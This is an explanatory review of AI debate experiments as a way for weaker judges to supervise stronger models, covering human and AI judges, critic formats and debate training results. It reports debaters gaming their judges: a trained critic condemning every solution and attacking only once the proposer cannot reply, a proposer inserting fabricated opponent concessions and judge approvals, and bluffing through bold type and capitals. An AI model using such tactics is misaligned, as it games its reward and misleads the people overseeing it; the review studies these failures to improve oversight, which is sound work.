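*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports debates about science fiction stories among 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team. In each debate, one debater defended the right answer to a question about a story, and the other defended a wrong one. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the short passages the debaters quoted. After each round, the judge gave each answer a probability and decided whether to hear more.

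If the judge ended with a probability of *p* for the right answer after asking for *t* extra rounds, the judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

Without extra rounds, a judge who ended on 50% scored −1, one who gave the right answer 90% scored −0.15, and one who gave the wrong answer 90% scored −3.3. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. Each extra round took 0.05 off the score, so it made sense only if the judge expected it to add at least that much, which is roughly the gain from moving from 80% to 83% on the right answer.

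Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. These scores are not zero-sum. If the judge stayed at 50%, both debaters scored −1, for a total of −2. If the judge ended on 90% for one side, the debaters scored −0.15 and −3.3, for a total of about −3.5. This gave them some shared interest in keeping the judge unsure. Kovařík had warned in 2020 about rewards that create shared interests.

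Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The probabilities judges gave were fairly accurate overall, but too high when they felt nearly certain. In a third of their mistakes, judges had ended the debate after a single round or just after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judges' final reasoning. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

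Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which judges already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Each judge said whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant for three rounds and answered again.

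Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was clearest for judges with mainstream views, whose answers changed from correct to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. For sceptical judges, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods was not statistically significant.

The judges' confidence was less encouraging. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25. A judge who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.21, better than the debate judges. They were most overconfident when they reported more than 80% confidence.

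This weakens the case for rewarding debaters according to the judge's credence. These judges often reported near certainty when they should have been unsure, so one debater would have received most of the reward in those cases, just as in cases that had been decided.

### When a weaker AI judge benefits from a critic

AI judges can rate far more debates than people can, but reading a debate doesn't always make their verdicts more accurate. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako removed the speeches from their debates and showed the judge only the proposed answers. The verdicts were at least as accurate as before in nearly every condition. The speeches had sometimes made the judge more likely to endorse wrong answers.

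Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, had more success with a different format. A strong model, the proposer, answers a question. A second copy of that model, the critic, states whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its chosen answer, with no critic.

They didn't want to rely on accuracy alone, because hearing only one side makes judges more likely to agree with it. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who approves everything is 60.8% accurate without catching any mistakes. So they scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers. The score for correct answers combines the share of them that the judge accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. The score for incorrect answers does the same with rejections. The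 average of the two scores, called macro-F1, is 1 for a perfect judge. A judge who approves everything gets 0.76 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
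| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy in the first five rows, but it beat showing the judge only the answer in just the first four. In the fifth, the proposer's defence of its answer had made the judge worse, and adding a critic only reversed that effect. On mathematics, the weakest judge did best when it saw no arguments.

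Julian Michael, a co-author of the 2023 study with human debaters, objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge that splits its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the third row, a judge that guessed but approved answers as often as the real judge did would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That is a gap of 0.011, compared with the real gap of 0.14. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful pairings, by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points.

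In their paper on the logic and coding tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that success depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and on the judge checking what the critic said. Successful judges had almost always done some checking of their own when they reached a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. With a critic, it mostly summarized what the critic had said.

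Where debate helped on these tasks, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. This suggests that a critic doesn't have to make judges too suspicious, at least when the critic is free to agree.

But the judges may have relied on the critic more than those checks suggest. On the coding problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reached the right verdict 87.5% of the time when the critic was right and 46.6% of the time when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder questions, which probably explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues thought the judge was likely "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. Such deference does little harm while the critic is usually right and gains nothing by misleading the judge, but a critic rewarded for getting answers rejected has a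 reason to exploit it.

### A critic that learned to reject everything

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters against copies of themselves can make a judge more accurate. The experimenters assigned the debaters answers to defend, so the paper couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

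In July 2026, a small team reported a training experiment in which the proposer chose its own answer. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. A model with 30 billion parameters played both proposer and critic, and a model with eight billion was the judge. The team used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, and compared four conditions:

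- **Known answers:** the proposer earned a reward for a correct final answer, and there was no judge.
- **No critic:** the judge read only the proposer's side.
- **Two turns:** the proposer gave a solution and the critic replied.
- **Four turns:** the proposer could also answer the critic, who then made a closing statement.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in all four conditions. As the team expected, training on known answers worked best and training without a critic worked worst. Both kinds of debate fell in between. When the team repeated the experiment with the 30-billion-parameter model as judge, the four conditions gave similar results. That judge could mark nearly every solution correctly at the start.

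However, both judges got worse in the four-turn debates. After the first 50 steps of a run of about 100, the smaller judge's verdicts were right much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The larger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly.

Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whatever its quality. It would say a proposal was incomplete or didn't meet the standard of a proof. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct and then attack it in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

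A strict concession rule would have punished this second trick, because the critic had accepted the solution in its first turn. But it would also have taught the critic never to accept a solution, even a correct one.

#### How the proposer improved anyway

The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected its correct work, probably because training depends on differences between rewards. For each problem, the team ran eight debates and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight.

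Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts 20% and 5%. Early on, a correct solution earns 0.5 more on average than a wrong one. Later it earns only 0.15 more, but training still favours correct solutions. The earlier comparison of default rules used this difference as the gain from telling the truth. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the difference would be zero and the proposer would stop learning from the verdicts.

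#### What the experiment says about an unsure judge

A critic can say "This isn't a complete proof" about almost any solution. The complaint doesn't identify an error, so the proposer has nothing specific to rebut. If a judge treats an incomplete proof as a wrong answer, the critic can win by making this complaint every time. The experiment is evidence that a trained critic will find and exploit such a weakness in its judge, even when its instructions include a reminder to seek the truth.

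The study doesn't show how much of the problem came from the judge's default rule. The team blamed two other features of the game. The critic was rewarded only for getting solutions rejected, not for honesty, and it always had the last word. The team didn't vary these features one at a time. The results also don't show whether the judge was unsure and sided with the critic or was confident that the critic was right. The main comparison used only one run of each condition, with a single random seed, and the team had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

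The judge could choose among three verdicts. The rewards were zero-sum overall, but the team doesn't explain in its account of the results what rewards the third verdict led to. The team wasn't sure the verdicts were defined correctly for this task, and thought redefining them might reduce the unfounded rejections.

They also suggested a large penalty for a critic if the proposer can show that its criticism is unfounded, much like the two-point penalty Demski proposed in 2020. They suggested having both debaters write their closing statements at the same time, too. They didn't know whether such changes would solve the problem or just lead the critic to a subtler trick.

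### Debate training that kept the judge accurate

Kenton and colleagues reported a better result a month later. Their debaters were copies of a more capable model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their problems were harder. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of them itself. The team ran the version without a critic three times and the version with a critic four times, and trained once on known answers for comparison.

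| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, a gain of only two percentage points. It helped more later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell after peaking while the judge's approval kept rising. This would be useful to developers on tasks with no known answers, where they couldn't tell when to stop training.

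Without a critic, Alice learned to write other people's opinions into her solutions. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many orders are possible for the remaining typing. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, which gave her 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon.

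Alice's solution included an imaginary review in which "Bob can't find flaws", followed by an imaginary judge who approved. She had in effect written her opponent's concession for him, and the real judge accepted her answer. Solutions like this made up about 90% of her output by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all of it by 60%. A judge should therefore count a concession only if the opponent made it in their own turn.

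When a real Bob replied, Alice stopped doing this. Bob often pointed out steps that she really had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, even under the honest broker instructions, because the reward for winning outweighed them.

#### Why this critic did less damage

Bob would have learned to fool this judge too if Kenton and colleagues hadn't limited his visible replies to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, his replies kept getting longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy fell sharply. They now think debate training will lead the critic to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. But a critic who has found a subtle error may need more than 150 words to explain it.

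They offered a different reason for the contrast with the July experiment. The model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems, and they thought this had led the team to limit the model's reasoning artificially. The DeepMind judge was also stronger, and it was instructed to judge only whether the final answer was right. A solution with a gap in its reasoning could still win unless it relied on an unproved advanced theorem, so complaining about an incomplete proof was less useful. Any of these differences might explain why one judge stayed accurate and the other didn't.

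When a debate focuses on final answers, Bob can find a real error in Alice's working without showing that her answer is wrong. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which debate would ideally make unnecessary.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic that can identify the right answer can convince the judge of it. They used the correct answers to train Bob, the critic, and kept Alice fixed. Bob became reasonably good at saying whether Alice's solution was correct when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. So some claims may stay undecided or receive the wrong verdict even when a debater can identify the right answer and is rewarded for convincing the judge of it.

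In a summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's lies matter only if they distort what Alice learns. Kenton and colleagues admit that Bob fell short of this ideal. He relied on bold type, capital letters and telling the judge that Alice had made a catastrophic mistake.

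### Whether the critic needs training

If a trained critic learns to bluff, developers might do better with an untrained one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined this in 2026 using best-of-*N*, in which researchers generate *N* answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. This lets them see what training might favour without having to train a model. The search program that chose the debaters' moves in the 2018 MNIST game served a similar purpose.

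The group took 28 questions of three kinds: programming problems, puzzles about coloured grids, and proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. For each question, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question therefore produced about 52,500 pieces of text and cost roughly $500. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then gave the probability that each solution was correct.

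On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy while raising the judge's approval. Adding a critic removed this effect. But choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to the accuracy of the chosen solutions, and the same was true of rebuttals.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, where preliminary runs with an untrained critic did no better than runs without a critic. The reason may be that best-of-*N* can only choose among things the model already writes, while a proposer in a long training run may gradually discover things that an unchanging critic never notices. Arcadia Alignment also had too few questions to detect a small benefit, and said its results didn't settle whether improving the critic was useful.

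#### A convincing check that was wrong

One of the group's examples is relevant to the rule that a challenge should include a specific check. The programming problem was to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network with several arms of equal length. The program used a formula that gives the right answer for the sample case but is wrong in general.

Two critiques applied the formula to a network with two arms of length one, where it gives 6. The first also put the correct value at 6 and reported no error, and the judge was then 59% confident in the program. The second put the correct value at 4, and the judge's confidence dropped to zero.

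The correct value is 5. The walker takes one step to the end of an arm and one step back, and then needs three more on average to reach the other end. So the formula is wrong, as the second critic said, but both critics had miscalculated. The judge had to answer with a single word and couldn't work through the case. It reached the right verdict because of a specific, false claim that it hadn't checked.

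Asking for a specific check therefore helps only if somebody runs it. Here, a short simulation would have shown that the value was neither 4 nor 6. A critic who made the same miscalculation could have defeated a correct program.

### Who speaks last

The critic had the last word in the July experiment and in the main DeepMind one. Kenton and colleagues thought this gave Bob a clear advantage, because he could tailor his attack to Alice's solution, while she had to write a solution that would withstand any attack.

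They tried letting Alice reply to Bob. With the normal judge, this made no difference. The weakened judge, which had often believed Bob's bluffs, stayed most accurate when Alice could reply, less accurate when Bob spoke last, and least accurate when there was no critic. When Alice could reply, training with the weakened judge produced solutions nearly as accurate as those from training with the normal judge and no reply.

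In her reply, Alice copied Bob's bold type and capital letters and accused him of misconduct, which was not what the designers had hoped for. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because the two debaters' exaggerations cancelled out.

Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal from the proposer improved accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where it made the judge more willing to accept wrong solutions. Speaking last can therefore help either side mislead the judge.

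Later speeches hardly mattered in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without them. The debaters wrote these speeches simultaneously, as the July team proposed for closing statements. But this doesn't show that simultaneous statements would stop a trained critic from bluffing, because none of the debaters in these experiments were trained to earn a reward.

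A reply adds information and also changes who speaks last, so none of these results measures the effect of speaking order alone. A clean test would keep the amount of text the same and vary only which debater speaks last.

### What the protocols did with undecided claims

The experiments also treated a judge's doubts in different ways, and some gave the opponent more freedom to agree than others.

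| Experiment | When the judge is unsure | Can the opponent agree? |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Each debater's score depends on the judge's probability | No, each must defend an assigned answer |
| Rahman and colleagues | The judge answers true or false and gives a confidence, which doesn't affect the debaters | No, each must defend an assigned answer |
| Elasky and colleagues | The judge must say correct or incorrect | Yes |
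| July 2026 training experiment | The judge has a third verdict, with no reported reward | Yes, but a win requires a rejection |
| Kenton and colleagues | The debaters share the reward according to eight votes | Yes, but this usually costs the critic reward |
| Arcadia Alignment | The judge's probability determines the score | No, the instructions forbid it |

Of these teams, only DeepMind changed the default rule while keeping everything else the same, in its preliminary trials with draws. Elasky and colleagues don't report separately how judges ruled when unsure, so their results can't show which side benefited from doubt.

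If the DeepMind judge always rejects what it can't confirm, all eight votes go to Bob, and the rule in practice is "opponent wins". If its votes differ, Bob can gain from small doubts. Kenton and colleagues found that his quibbles about wording occasionally won him some votes but rarely a majority. A quibble that wins two of the eight votes earns him 0.25, while a concession that convinces the judge earns him nothing. Under a majority vote, the same quibble would also earn nothing, but five votes would win him the whole reward.

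Elasky and colleagues have described a reward for future training that would reduce the disadvantage of agreeing. When the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gets anything, unless both are wrong and both receive a penalty.

Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and Bob knows that Alice's answer is right. If he bluffs by raising a false objection, and it fools the judge with probability *s*, he scores *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1 on average. Agreeing scores 0, so he should bluff only if he expects to fool the judge more than half the time. In the DeepMind game, a bluff scores *s* on average and a convincing concession scores 0, so bluffing is better whenever it has any chance of success.

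The penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer is meant to stop the two debaters from simply approving each other's work. To apply it, developers must find out when both are wrong, which is hard when neither debater has a reason to tell the judge. Developers could use questions with known answers, but the debaters might then learn to be careful only on questions of that kind.
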